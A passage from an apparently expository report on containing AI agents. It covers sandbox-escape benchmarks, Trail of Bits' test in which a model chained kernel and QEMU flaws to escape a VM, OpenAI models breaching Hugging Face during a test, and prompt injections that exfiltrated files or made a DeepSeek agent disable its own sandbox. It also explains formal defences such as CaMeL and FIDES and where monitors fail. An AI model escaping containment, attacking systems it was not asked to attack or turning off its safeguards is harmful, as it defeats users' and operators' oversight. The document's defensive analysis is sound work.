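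These results were out of date within months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. In all 14 of its failed attempts, it crashed its own sandbox. If it made the full 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84 percent of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed 30 to 32 times each, so on the same assumption they succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Part of the improvement may come from a higher token limit, which was 100 million per attempt for the newer models, 40 times the original. Developers have since released stronger models, and the public scenarios are now too easy to show how much stronger they are.

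Every scenario in the benchmark had a planted weakness and nobody was monitoring the attempts, so the results don't show how often a model would escape from a well-configured and fully patched container. Careful configuration would remove the easier weaknesses, and installing updates promptly would remove most of the harder ones. But careful configuration is difficult even for specialists. While the benchmark was being developed, models found four unintended ways out, two of them through default login credentials in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on Docker alone, and cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum.

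### Escapes from virtual machines

In August 2026 a hypervisor failed too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which the security company had early access. A researcher asked the model to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The virtual machine used KVM and QEMU, a monitor with many features. The host was a workstation running Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates.

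After about an hour, the agent crashed the host with an exploit it had written for a kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. Trail of Bits counts this as the first of three escapes, although the machine crashed before the agent could read the file. The researcher updated the kernel, and the agent then escaped by combining two flaws in the library that gives the virtual machine its network connection. The library's developers had already fixed both, but Debian 12 still shipped a vulnerable version, and nobody had registered one of the fixes as a security fix.

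For the third round, the researcher rebuilt QEMU and the network library from their latest source code. In roughly 12 hours, the agent found several previously unreported flaws. It combined three of them with a fourth flaw, which Linux developers had fixed but Debian had not, to produce a reliable escape. The researcher mainly restarted the machine when the agent froze it.

Parts of the setup made the task easier. The agent ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, so it could inspect the host's software directly. The researcher accepted the risk that the agent would cheat because anyone could check the final exploit for it. An agent that started inside the virtual machine would have had to learn more by trial and error, and in normal use someone might have noticed the crashes. The researcher had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, but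 this probably made little difference because the agent tried to exploit those flaws and found them too unreliable. The escape still relied on three flaws that had no fix when the agent found them, so installing updates promptly would not have removed them.

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, introduced Trail of Bits' conclusion with the words "It won't work". That is broader than the result, because the agent escaped from QEMU but not from Firecracker. It did crash the Firecracker host through kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed, and the company thinks it might have escaped with more time. One failed attack is weak evidence that Firecracker is harder to escape, but the difference is plausible because two of the four flaws in the final QEMU escape were in QEMU and its network library, which Firecracker doesn't use. The other two were in KVM, which it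 does use. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, a QEMU maintainer said that one of the flawed features was needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003.

Another escape needed no flaw in the hypervisor. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could run in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that after researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder and sent one short message, the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac. The virtual machine had write access to the Mac's files through a shared folder that only the virtual machine's administrator was supposed to use. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let the agent become administrator and reach the user's login keys and cloud credentials.

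Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been exposed. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* notes that Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, more than a month before the researchers published, so "zero-day" is misleading. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. The next version ran in the cloud by default, but people who ran it locally were still at risk unless they changed their settings.

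*A field guide to sandboxes for AI* distinguishes a sandbox's boundary, which an attacker has to break through, from its policy, which determines what code inside may access. Cowork had a strong boundary, but its policy gave the guest's administrator access to the whole Mac. A virtual machine is meant to protect the host even if an attacker controls the guest's kernel, but in Cowork that kernel was the only thing protecting the user's files.

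Sharing files safely is hard even when the policy is sensible. *Docker Sandboxes* (stack.watch) lists two flaws from 2026 in Docker's microVM product, with severity scores of 9.4 and 8.7 out of 10. One was in the code that shares files with a Mac, and the other in the code that relays connections from guest to host.

### Does an agent count as an attacker?

Wang and Zheng argue that an agent on a developer's own computer needs something lighter than a virtual machine, because it may install packages, run tests and start scripts dozens of times a minute. Starting a new Docker container for each of 30 commands would add about nine seconds of waiting, compared with a fifth of a second under Sandlock. Keeping one container open for the whole session would avoid most of that delay, but every command would then have the same permissions. Sandlock can give each stage of a task different permissions,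 such as no network access for the stage that reads untrusted text. Sandlock can also hold back changes to files until the surrounding software accepts them, and it works without administrator rights. In a small test, it correctly handled all ten permitted and forbidden actions.

The dispute is about which attacks such a sandbox has to withstand. Wang and Zheng expect agents to run code that an attacker has influenced, but they trust the host's kernel and exclude attacks on it. Their design suits an agent that deletes the wrong folder, or follows an injected instruction to upload a password file, because the kernel can refuse both actions. For hostile customers who share a machine, they recommend a microVM instead.

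The 2026 tests are evidence against making that exclusion for an agent running on a strong model. GPT 5.6-Cyber wrote an exploit for a recently disclosed kernel flaw in about an hour. Many of the original SandboxEscapeBench attempts cost around a dollar each, so an attacker can afford to try repeatedly. An agent may also attack systems that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's models did when they breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

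Wang and Zheng's position has some merit. The models in both escape tests were told to break out, which an ordinary coding assistant is not. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also reduced the cyber safeguards on the models in the Hugging Face incident, and that the public versions have stronger ones. An escape during everyday work is therefore much less likely than the test results might suggest. But that lower likelihood depends on the model's training and classifiers, and a sandbox is supposed to hold when those fail.

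Supporters of Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine, base the choice of isolation on what the agent does. In an article by Superuser, Janet Kuo says that agents that run generated code, use a shell or interact with the network need their own kernel, while agents that only summarize text may be fine in standard containers. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* reports that Docker, whose business grew from containers, also recommends microVMs for autonomous software that needs extensive use of Docker but can't be trusted with the host. Both are promoting products, though Docker is also conceding a limit of the product it became known for.

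Developers can combine the two approaches. An agent can work inside one microVM for a whole session while a process sandbox restricts each command it runs there. The microVM then adds its start-up time only once per session.

### One layer or two

In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), Red Hat tested this combination. One layer was a product Red Hat sells, OpenShift sandboxed containers, which uses Kata microVMs. The other was OpenShell, a process sandbox from Nvidia with a proxy that allows connections only to approved addresses. Red Hat tried two attacks on the same agent in each of three setups. The first sent the agent's stored settings, which can include passwords and keys, to an attacker's server. The second used Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017, to change a file that other containers could see.

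| Protection | Data theft | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Succeeded | Blocked |
| OpenShell only | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

These results follow almost directly from the setup. The microVM had no filter on outgoing traffic, although an operator could have added one without OpenShell, and the host's kernel lacked the fix for Copy Fail. Red Hat also ran the attack commands itself instead of trying to trick the model into running them, which is a fair way to test what happens once a model has been tricked. The test illustrates why the two layers stop different attacks, but it can't show how often either would stop a determined attacker.

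Red Hat argues that filters like OpenShell's can't stop Copy Fail, because blocking the part of the kernel it uses would break encryption software. Docker, however, has published a way to protect containers on unpatched kernels with seccomp and similar filters. But engineers can write such a filter only after somebody has found the flaw, and nobody found this one for nine years.

It also matters whether the proxy runs inside the virtual machine or on the host. Red Hat ran OpenShell inside the microVM, so its proxy shared a kernel with the agent. The company acknowledges that a kernel exploit could corrupt a security tool placed there. Copy Fail did not work inside the microVM, but an agent with a different exploit for the guest's kernel might disable the proxy and send data out without escaping to the host. Red Hat did not test an attack that combined these two steps. Docker's microVM sandboxes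 put the proxy on the host, so an agent would have to escape the virtual machine before it could tamper with the proxy. The host can also keep the credentials, as CoSAI recommends, so an agent that takes over the guest's kernel won't find them there.

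## Which properties can be proved for an agent that uses tools?

Even a perfect sandbox lets an agent use the tools its developer gave it, so a mail assistant that can pay invoices may still pay the wrong account. Preventing that requires rules about individual actions and the data they carry. Researchers have proved that software can enforce some of these rules whatever the model does. They have also proved that a monitor cannot enforce other rules, including secrecy, if it watches only what the agent actually does.

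### Rules about a single run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". Whether a run breaks such a rule can't depend on other runs, and any violation must occur at a definite step. A run can't make up for a violation later, because the program might stop before it does.

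Schneider gives the example of a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The rule is easy to enforce because the monitor only has to remember whether a read has happened. But it would be impractical for a mail assistant, which could not reply to anyone after opening an attachment.

A promise that the agent will eventually answer is not a safety property, because an answer could still come however long the user has waited. A promise to answer within 60 seconds is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

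If one monitor enforces a list of payees and another enforces a weekly limit, together they enforce both rules. A company can therefore add a rule without weakening the old ones, although each addition may block more legitimate work.

### Why secrecy compares several runs

Suppose the assistant tells a supplier that payment will come on Friday. Whether this reveals the user's bank balance depends on what the assistant would have written if the balance had been different. If it always names Friday, the supplier learns nothing about the balance. If it names Friday only when the account is nearly empty, the supplier learns that the account is nearly empty. The message is the same in both cases, so a monitor with access only to this run can't distinguish them.

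The standard definition of secrecy, called noninterference, therefore compares runs. For a program without randomness, it requires that

*output*(*p*, *s*₁) = *output*(*p*, *s*₂)

for every public input *p* and every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Blocking some runs can create a leak. Suppose the assistant picks Monday or Friday at random, regardless of the balance. If a monitor stops every run in which the balance is low and the assistant picks Monday, a supplier who hears "Monday" can work out that the balance is high. Safety properties don't have this problem, since removing some runs can't make the remaining runs violate the property.

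A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule that blocks some harmless behaviour along with the leak. Information-flow control works this way. The software labels each piece of data according to who may read it (confidentiality) or whether an outsider could have written it (integrity). Anything the program computes from the data inherits the label, and rules limit which actions may use data with a given label.

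### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to agents in CaMeL (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it repairs a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, where a model without tools reads untrusted text for a model with tools. The reading model can't call a tool, but it can return a false answer, such as an attacker's address in place of a colleague's. The model with tools then sends a document to that address without having seen the attacker's text.

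Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to pay Northgate, a supplier, the amount on its latest invoice. An attacker has sent an email that looks like Northgate's invoice and says that the company has changed its bank account. In CaMeL, a planning model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
invoice = latest_email(about="Northgate invoice")
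amount  = ask_reader("How much is due?", invoice, type=number)
account = saved_payee("Northgate")
pay(account, amount)
```

The planning model finishes writing the program before anything opens the email, so text in the email can't add or remove a step. A separate reading model then extracts the amount. This model has no tools, so it can't follow an instruction in the email to forward the mailbox, and the program accepts only a number from it.

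An interpreter runs the program line by line and tracks where each value came from. The invoice came from outside, so both it and the amount taken from it are labeled untrusted. The account number came from the user's list of payees and stays trusted. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they are tags on data rather than the unforgeable references that operating systems use.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. A sensible payment policy might require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount up to €1,000. This payment passes, and the money goes to Northgate's saved account.

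The labels matter more if the user says, "Pay Northgate using the details in its email." The program then has to get the account number from the reading model as well, and the model returns the attacker's account. Nothing in the plan prevents the payment, but the number is labeled as coming from the email, so the policy blocks the call or requires the user's approval.

### What the benchmark results show

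*AgentDojo* has 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and online banking, and 629 security tests. Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without a defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites 67 percent, the figure from the first version.

Other groups have had less success with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and compares it with adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, another system that applies rules to tool calls.

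| System | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

*AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini and also found that CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced the share of completed tasks by more than half. Differences in the model and in the code connecting CaMeL to the benchmark may explain part of the gap from the original result. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed.

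Zero successful attacks in 629 tests would normally rule out only failure rates above about 0.5 percent. CaMeL's design is stronger evidence of its security, because if the labels are right and every payment goes through the check, no wording in an email can make the agent send money to an untrusted account.

That argument depends on the interpreter tracking every operation on the data. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that work through a shell, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each of five models, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. Its conclusion covers only this adaptation, not CaMeL in general. A plausible reason is that a shell command can combine and send data without the interpreter tracking it.

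Extending CaMeL to teams of agents seems less of a problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), protecting each agent separately caused most of the drop in completed tasks, and protecting the messages between agents generally added a smaller drop.

### Closing gaps in the tracking

CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for information to escape the tracking. First, CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the program leaves a variable unchanged because of a secret, the variable's value reveals something about the secret but keeps its public label. Second, ordinary, untracked code around the interpreter retries a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can release one bit, and 256 retries could release a 256-bit key.

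Both leaks require a program that exploits them. An attacker who can only send emails cannot write one, because the planning model never reads the emails. The leaks matter if the planning model is hostile or if the user pastes in a prompt from an attacker. A guarantee for every possible output of the model has to cover those cases.

The LLMbda calculus, a language for agents by Garby and colleagues, closes the first gap by stopping a run whenever a decision based on a secret would change something public. This sometimes stops a harmless run. Their noninterference theorem applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. An observer can still learn something about a secret from whether a run finishes, but the theorem limits how much. If two secrets lead to runs that fail to finish with probabilities *d*₁ and *d*₂, the observable results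 can differ by at most (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2 in statistical distance, so nothing leaks this way if every run finishes.

An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem does not rule out such attacks, because it covers which data can influence which results, not whether a permitted influence does harm.

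### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES. The model chooses each tool call after seeing earlier results, whereas CaMeL needs a complete program at the start. If a result would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but from then on the whole conversation carries the variable's label.

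Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to it. The second allows data to go only to people permitted to read it by its label. FIDES can apply the trust requirement to selected parts of a call. For Northgate's invoice, it could require that trusted data determine the decision to pay and the account number, but accept the amount from an email.

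The formal result is about a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls made in a run. Writing ≈ for "looks the same to the attacker", explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a message, but an attacker can still learn something from which calls the agent made. If the assistant asks a supplier for more time only when the balance is low, the request reveals that the balance is low, even though the message does not mention it. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any public action after the agent had read a secret. That would be close to Schneider's rule against sending after reading.

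The result assumes that the labels are correct, that tools pass them on properly, and that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The proof also assumes the model is deterministic, whereas Garby and colleagues allow for randomness.

No attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES when policy checks were on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was real. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent, so hiding data helped a great deal but did not replace the checks. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This gave FIDES an advantage it would not have in normal use, because a developer who labels a real mailbox has no list of future attacks.

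### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to prove that each action is acceptable. The people involved write down conditions that must always hold, and before each tool call the agent must supply a proof that the call preserves them. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and performs the call only if the proof is valid. Finding the proof is the hard part, and it is left to the agent. As with seL4's proofs, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

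In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Suppose it has committed €900 and is about to book another room for up to €800, including fees. It can prove that the total will be at most €1,700. If it then tries to book a third room for up to €400, the total could reach €2,100, so it cannot prove that the total will stay within the limit, and the Airlock blocks the booking.

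Let *C* be the agreed conditions, *v* the information the agent can see, and *D* a model of the states that a tool call might produce. Leaving aside delays, the agent must prove that

if *s* fits *v*, *C*(*s*) holds, and *D* allows the call to lead from *s* to *s*′, then *C*(*s*′) holds

for every pair of states *s* and *s*′. The proof has to cover everything the agent can't see and every reply the tool might give. The agent must also show that *D* allows at least one result. Without that requirement, it could "prove" anything about a call that the model doesn't cover. Since the situation may change while the agent prepares its proof, the full version also covers a limited number of steps that the Airlock takes in the meantime.

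The main theorem is that the conditions hold throughout the contract, for any agent and any sequence of requests. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed, and that the Airlock's routine for starting and maintaining the contract preserves the conditions. The tool models must also include everything that can happen during a call. If a hotel can add a charge that the tool's model omits, the family may spend more than €2,000 even though every proof was valid.

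The theorem itself covers only the Airlock's records. To reach a conclusion about the family's actual money and passport, Ciliberto and colleagues also assume that the records describe the world correctly and that the conditions are strong enough to give the protection the family wants. The result applies to every agent only if agents can act only through the Airlock. A sandbox usually ensures this, so an escape like the one Trail of Bits demonstrated would make this assumption false.

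In the passport example, the system keeps a secret without tracking it. The agent can ask the Airlock to send the passport but never sees its contents, so it can't copy them. This is simpler than information-flow control, but it works only when the agent can do its job without reading the data.

The hotel ratings still depend on a model's judgement. The family and the agency agree on a model and a prompt to rate each hotel from photos and reviews, and under the contract the result counts as the truth. A hotel could plant text in its reviews to raise its rating. The theorem would still hold, because it concerns the recorded rating, not the hotel's quality.

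### What a correct proof can leave out

The payment to Northgate has the same weakness. If the invoice was for €95, the attacker's email could claim €950, which is within the limit. CaMeL and FIDES would both allow the payment under that policy, as would a contract that required only an approved payee and a maximum amount. To catch the false amount, the assistant would need a trusted source for the right one, such as the original order.

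False text can also do harm without affecting any tool call. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the isolated model return an empty summary. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a line telling the reader to forward a file to an outside address. If the agent repeats the line in its summary, the user may follow it. CaMeL's policies apply only to the agent's actions, so they can't prevent this.

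The FIDES proof does not cover side channels such as timing and the size of network packets. Tallam and Miller describe a program that repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times. None of the requests contains the number, but anyone with the access log can learn it by counting them. Limiting the repetitions would limit this leak, and combining the requests into one would remove the count. Timing leaks are harder to prevent, as the unfinished work on seL4 shows.

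CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user's request is genuine. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, CaMeL would have treated the employee's prompt as trusted and planned the credential theft. A policy that forbade sending credentials to outside addresses could still have stopped the theft. Under Proof-Carrying Contracts, the conditions hold whatever the agent has read, so a clause against disclosing the credentials would also have worked if someone had included it and the employee could not remove it.

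### How labels spread

When a model receives several pieces of text together, nobody can tell reliably which of them influenced its answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the answer inherits every label. If Anna and Ben may read one message, and Ben and Carla may read another, then only Ben may read a summary of both. With a dozen messages, there may be nobody the assistant can send the summary to. Integrity has the same problem, because a single email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted and blocks every later payment.

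Costa and colleagues measured how much this reduces task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Task area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

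Adding checks to an ordinary agent cut the share of tasks it completed from 84 to 42 percent, averaged with equal weight for each area, and FIDES raised it to 50 percent. Travel is an exception because its policies allow many actions even after the agent has read untrusted text. FIDES did worse there mainly because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

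A better model can't recover all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The policy is meant to stop outside text from causing payments, so it blocks these tasks whenever the file is untrusted. The user wants the agent to obey this file, but the labels record only that an outsider could have written it.

More precise labels could reduce the spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each input contributes to an answer, for instance by removing an input and checking whether the agent's actions change. Researchers might also trace the influence inside the model. Either method would replace a conservative assumption with an estimate that an attacker could try to distort.

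### What exceptions cost

Most useful systems need controlled exceptions. Declassification releases selected secret data, and endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. If the assistant has to decide whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. A policy can then let the assistant create a calendar event based on that answer, because the answer gives the email's author only one bit of influence.

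Even one bit of information may control a large decision. If the question is whether a customer has agreed to a €5,000 contract, an attacker needs only to change "no" to "yes". Small exceptions also add up, since ten yes-or-no answers let whoever wrote an email choose among as many as 1,024 combinations.

Exceptions also make a system harder to audit. Garby and colleagues point out that when FIDES accepts such an answer, a reviewer can't tell from the run whether the exception was used as intended or in an attack. In their own language, the programmer must mark every endorsement in the code. They prove that endorsing data as trustworthy doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, so a mistaken endorsement may cause a bad payment but can't by itself leak a confidential message.

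Another option is to ask the user to approve each exception, but users tire of frequent requests. Tallam and Miller propose a quick confirmation when untrusted data would change the user's own files, and stronger approval when it would affect an email or a bank transfer. They did not test this on CaMeL. Signatures can help with some decisions, such as whether to follow a software library's documentation, but a signature proves only who wrote a text, not that it is safe.

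### Who writes the rules?

All these systems enforce rules that must be supplied from outside, and writing those rules is the largest gap. The CaMeL paper lists the need for users to write and maintain policies as an important limitation. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble with Amazon's permission system and doubts that ordinary users will do better. CaMeL also uses a separate policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that an organization with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

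A machine can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule has a precise meaning and refers to a known set of actions. "Do not share sensitive data" has neither. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating such instructions into formal rules and states what a correct translation would require. For every state *s* that the system can reach and every action *a*,

the formal rule allows *a* in *s* if and only if the original instruction allows *a* in *s*

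English instructions often don't specify exactly which actions are allowed. Suppose a user tells the assistant to pay the usual suppliers. A language model might translate this as "pay anyone who has received at least three payments in the past year". This rule is precise enough for a monitor to enforce perfectly, but it allows a payment to a supplier the user dismissed last month and blocks one to a new landlord the user obviously wants to pay.

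A translator first needs to know what the words refer to, such as which records define a "usual" supplier. Somebody then has to compare the translated rule with the original instruction, and any program that does this by interpreting English will also make mistakes. The position paper treats both problems as unsolved and calls for a limit on how far a translation can differ from the instruction.

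If a model translated 98 percent of requests into rules correctly, 20 of every 1,000 tasks would run under a wrong rule, even if the monitor enforced every rule exactly. Some of the wrong rules would be too strict, which is inconvenient but fairly safe, and others would allow things the user never wanted. An attacker who could influence the translation would not need to defeat the monitor, so the translating model should not read untrusted text. That is difficult if the user asks the agent to follow a supplier's payment terms, because the terms are themselves untrusted text.

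Proof-Carrying Contracts reduces part of this work. A family can state a budget without listing every acceptable sequence of bookings, and developers can reuse reviewed templates for common tasks. The paper acknowledges that enforcement cannot repair a contract that specifies the wrong thing.

People can also write a few fixed outer rules to which a model can only add restrictions. For the mail assistant, an administrator might set a list of payees and a weekly limit, and a model might narrow these for each request. A bad translation could then stop the assistant from working, but it could not allow a payment outside the administrator's limits.

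The table below sorts properties of the mail assistant by what anyone can currently establish about them.

| Property | Status | Reason or main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes to an account outside a fixed list | Provable now | Every payment passes the monitor; the agent can't change the list |
| Total commitments stay within a budget | Provable now | The tool models include all fees and outside changes |
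| The assistant doesn't copy a labelled secret into a message to someone who may not read it | Provable now | Labels are correct; tracking has no gaps |
| A stranger's text can't determine who receives a payment | Provable now | The user's request is genuine; labels are correct; no exception allows it |
| Programs on the same computer can't read each other's memory | Provable now, on some versions of seL4 | The hardware and configuration meet the proof's assumptions |
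| The reading model extracts the right amount from an invoice | Only measurable | Accuracy depends on the model and the invoices |
| The assistant completes its tasks under the rules | Only measurable | Results depend on the model, tasks and policies |
| Secrets don't leak through timing on ordinary processors | Only measurable | Tests can find leaks but can't show that none remain |
| Rules written by a model match what users wanted in a sample of requests | Only measurable | People have to judge each case |
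| The rules match the user's intention in every situation | Not yet definable | The request may not settle every case |
| The assistant never shares anything sensitive | Not yet definable | What counts as sensitive depends on context |
| The assistant never does harm | Not yet definable | Nobody has a general formal definition of harm |

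## How have the boundaries of deployed agents failed?

Few of the agents people use today come with proofs of this kind. Developers instead combine standard isolation software with permission prompts, network filters and their own code. Security researchers found most of the failures described here and reported them to the developers, so these cases show how an attacker could have got through, but rarely that one did. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its own failures in three products released over two years.

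### Three products, three designs

On claude.ai, Claude can write code and run it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. None of the code runs on the user's machine, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude can't keep files in the container after the session ends or open files on the user's computer.

Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and can use its files, shell and network. The first version could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic later added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on the Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Because the agent can still read files freely, the network rule is the main protection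 against data theft. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run outside it.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, most of whom can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The user chooses a folder to share with the virtual machine, and can make the folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Passwords stay in the host's keychain.

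At first, the software that runs the agent's loop was inside the virtual machine too, so nothing outside could grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, which it says made little difference to security. It also moved out the local servers that connect the agent to other tools, partly because some have to work with programs on the host. The virtual machine no longer limits those tools, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

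Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Cowork's virtual machine could access only the selected folder and a settings folder on the host. Accomplish AI later escaped from Cowork, showing that this was untrue for an agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The isolation also kept out the monitoring software that companies install on their computers. Company administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live in the same way.

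### What users approve

Claude Code's permission prompts were supposed to give a person control over every risky step. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93 percent of them, and that people paid less attention to each prompt the more they saw. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. Most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the 93 percent doesn't prove carelessness. How often users approve harmful requests matters more, but the figure doesn't separate those from harmless ones. Still, at that rate a user approves about 13 requests for each one they refuse, which is poor practice for spotting a harmful one.

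The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84 percent, because the agent could do most of its work inside the boundary without asking permission. That leaves developers more time for each decision, although the figure doesn't measure whether they decide better.

Experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to let it work and step in when it goes off course. Anthropic considers this kind of oversight fallible too, because noticing a problem takes skill and attention, especially when commands are complicated or one person supervises several agents. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier in auto mode, which wrongly blocks only about 0.4 percent of harmless commands, but it is still a model-level safeguard with its own failure rate. A person can also approve something harmful in good faith, like the employee in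 Anthropic's phishing exercise who pasted in the attacker's prompt.

### Approval at the wrong time

When a user opens a project in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had answered. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file in a shared project. The file defined a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read project settings while starting up, so the hook could run on the computer of anyone who opened the project to review it.

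The model played no part in this, so better training would have made no difference. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by waiting for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's settings. Half a century earlier, Saltzer and Schroeder had included start-up in their principle of complete mediation. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request arriving from the internet.

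Approval can also go out of date. A user can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and keep that version, but a tool on somebody else's server can change after the user has approved it. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a similar problem with add-ons for Docker's agent sandboxes. A malicious update to an approved add-on could redirect the user's API keys, which give access to paid services, to an attacker's server. Docker has fixed the flaw.

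In another product, the agent could remove the boundary without approval. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that an attacker's text could make an agent in DeepSeek's software switch off the sandbox that protected the user's files. DeepSeek has released fixed versions. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, and however strong a sandbox is while running, it fails that requirement if the program inside can turn it off.

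### Theft through an approved domain

Cowork's network filter let the agent connect only to domains on an approved list, or allowlist. The list included Anthropic's API, the service through which software uses Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside report showed that an attacker could use this access to steal files. The attack started with a malicious file in the user's shared folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the API was on the allowlist. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was stolen.

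Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now recommends thinking of each entry as a grant of capability, because approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. If *D* is the set of approved domains and *F*(*d*) is the set of functions reachable at domain *d*, the allowlist grants

⋃ *F*(*d*), taken over every *d* in *D*

Even a short list can grant a great deal of authority. Suppose a developer approves a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries. If the site also accepts uploads, the agent may be able to publish the developer's private code there. Nothing in Cowork checked whose account received the files, just as the gym's booking service didn't check whose booking the agent changed.

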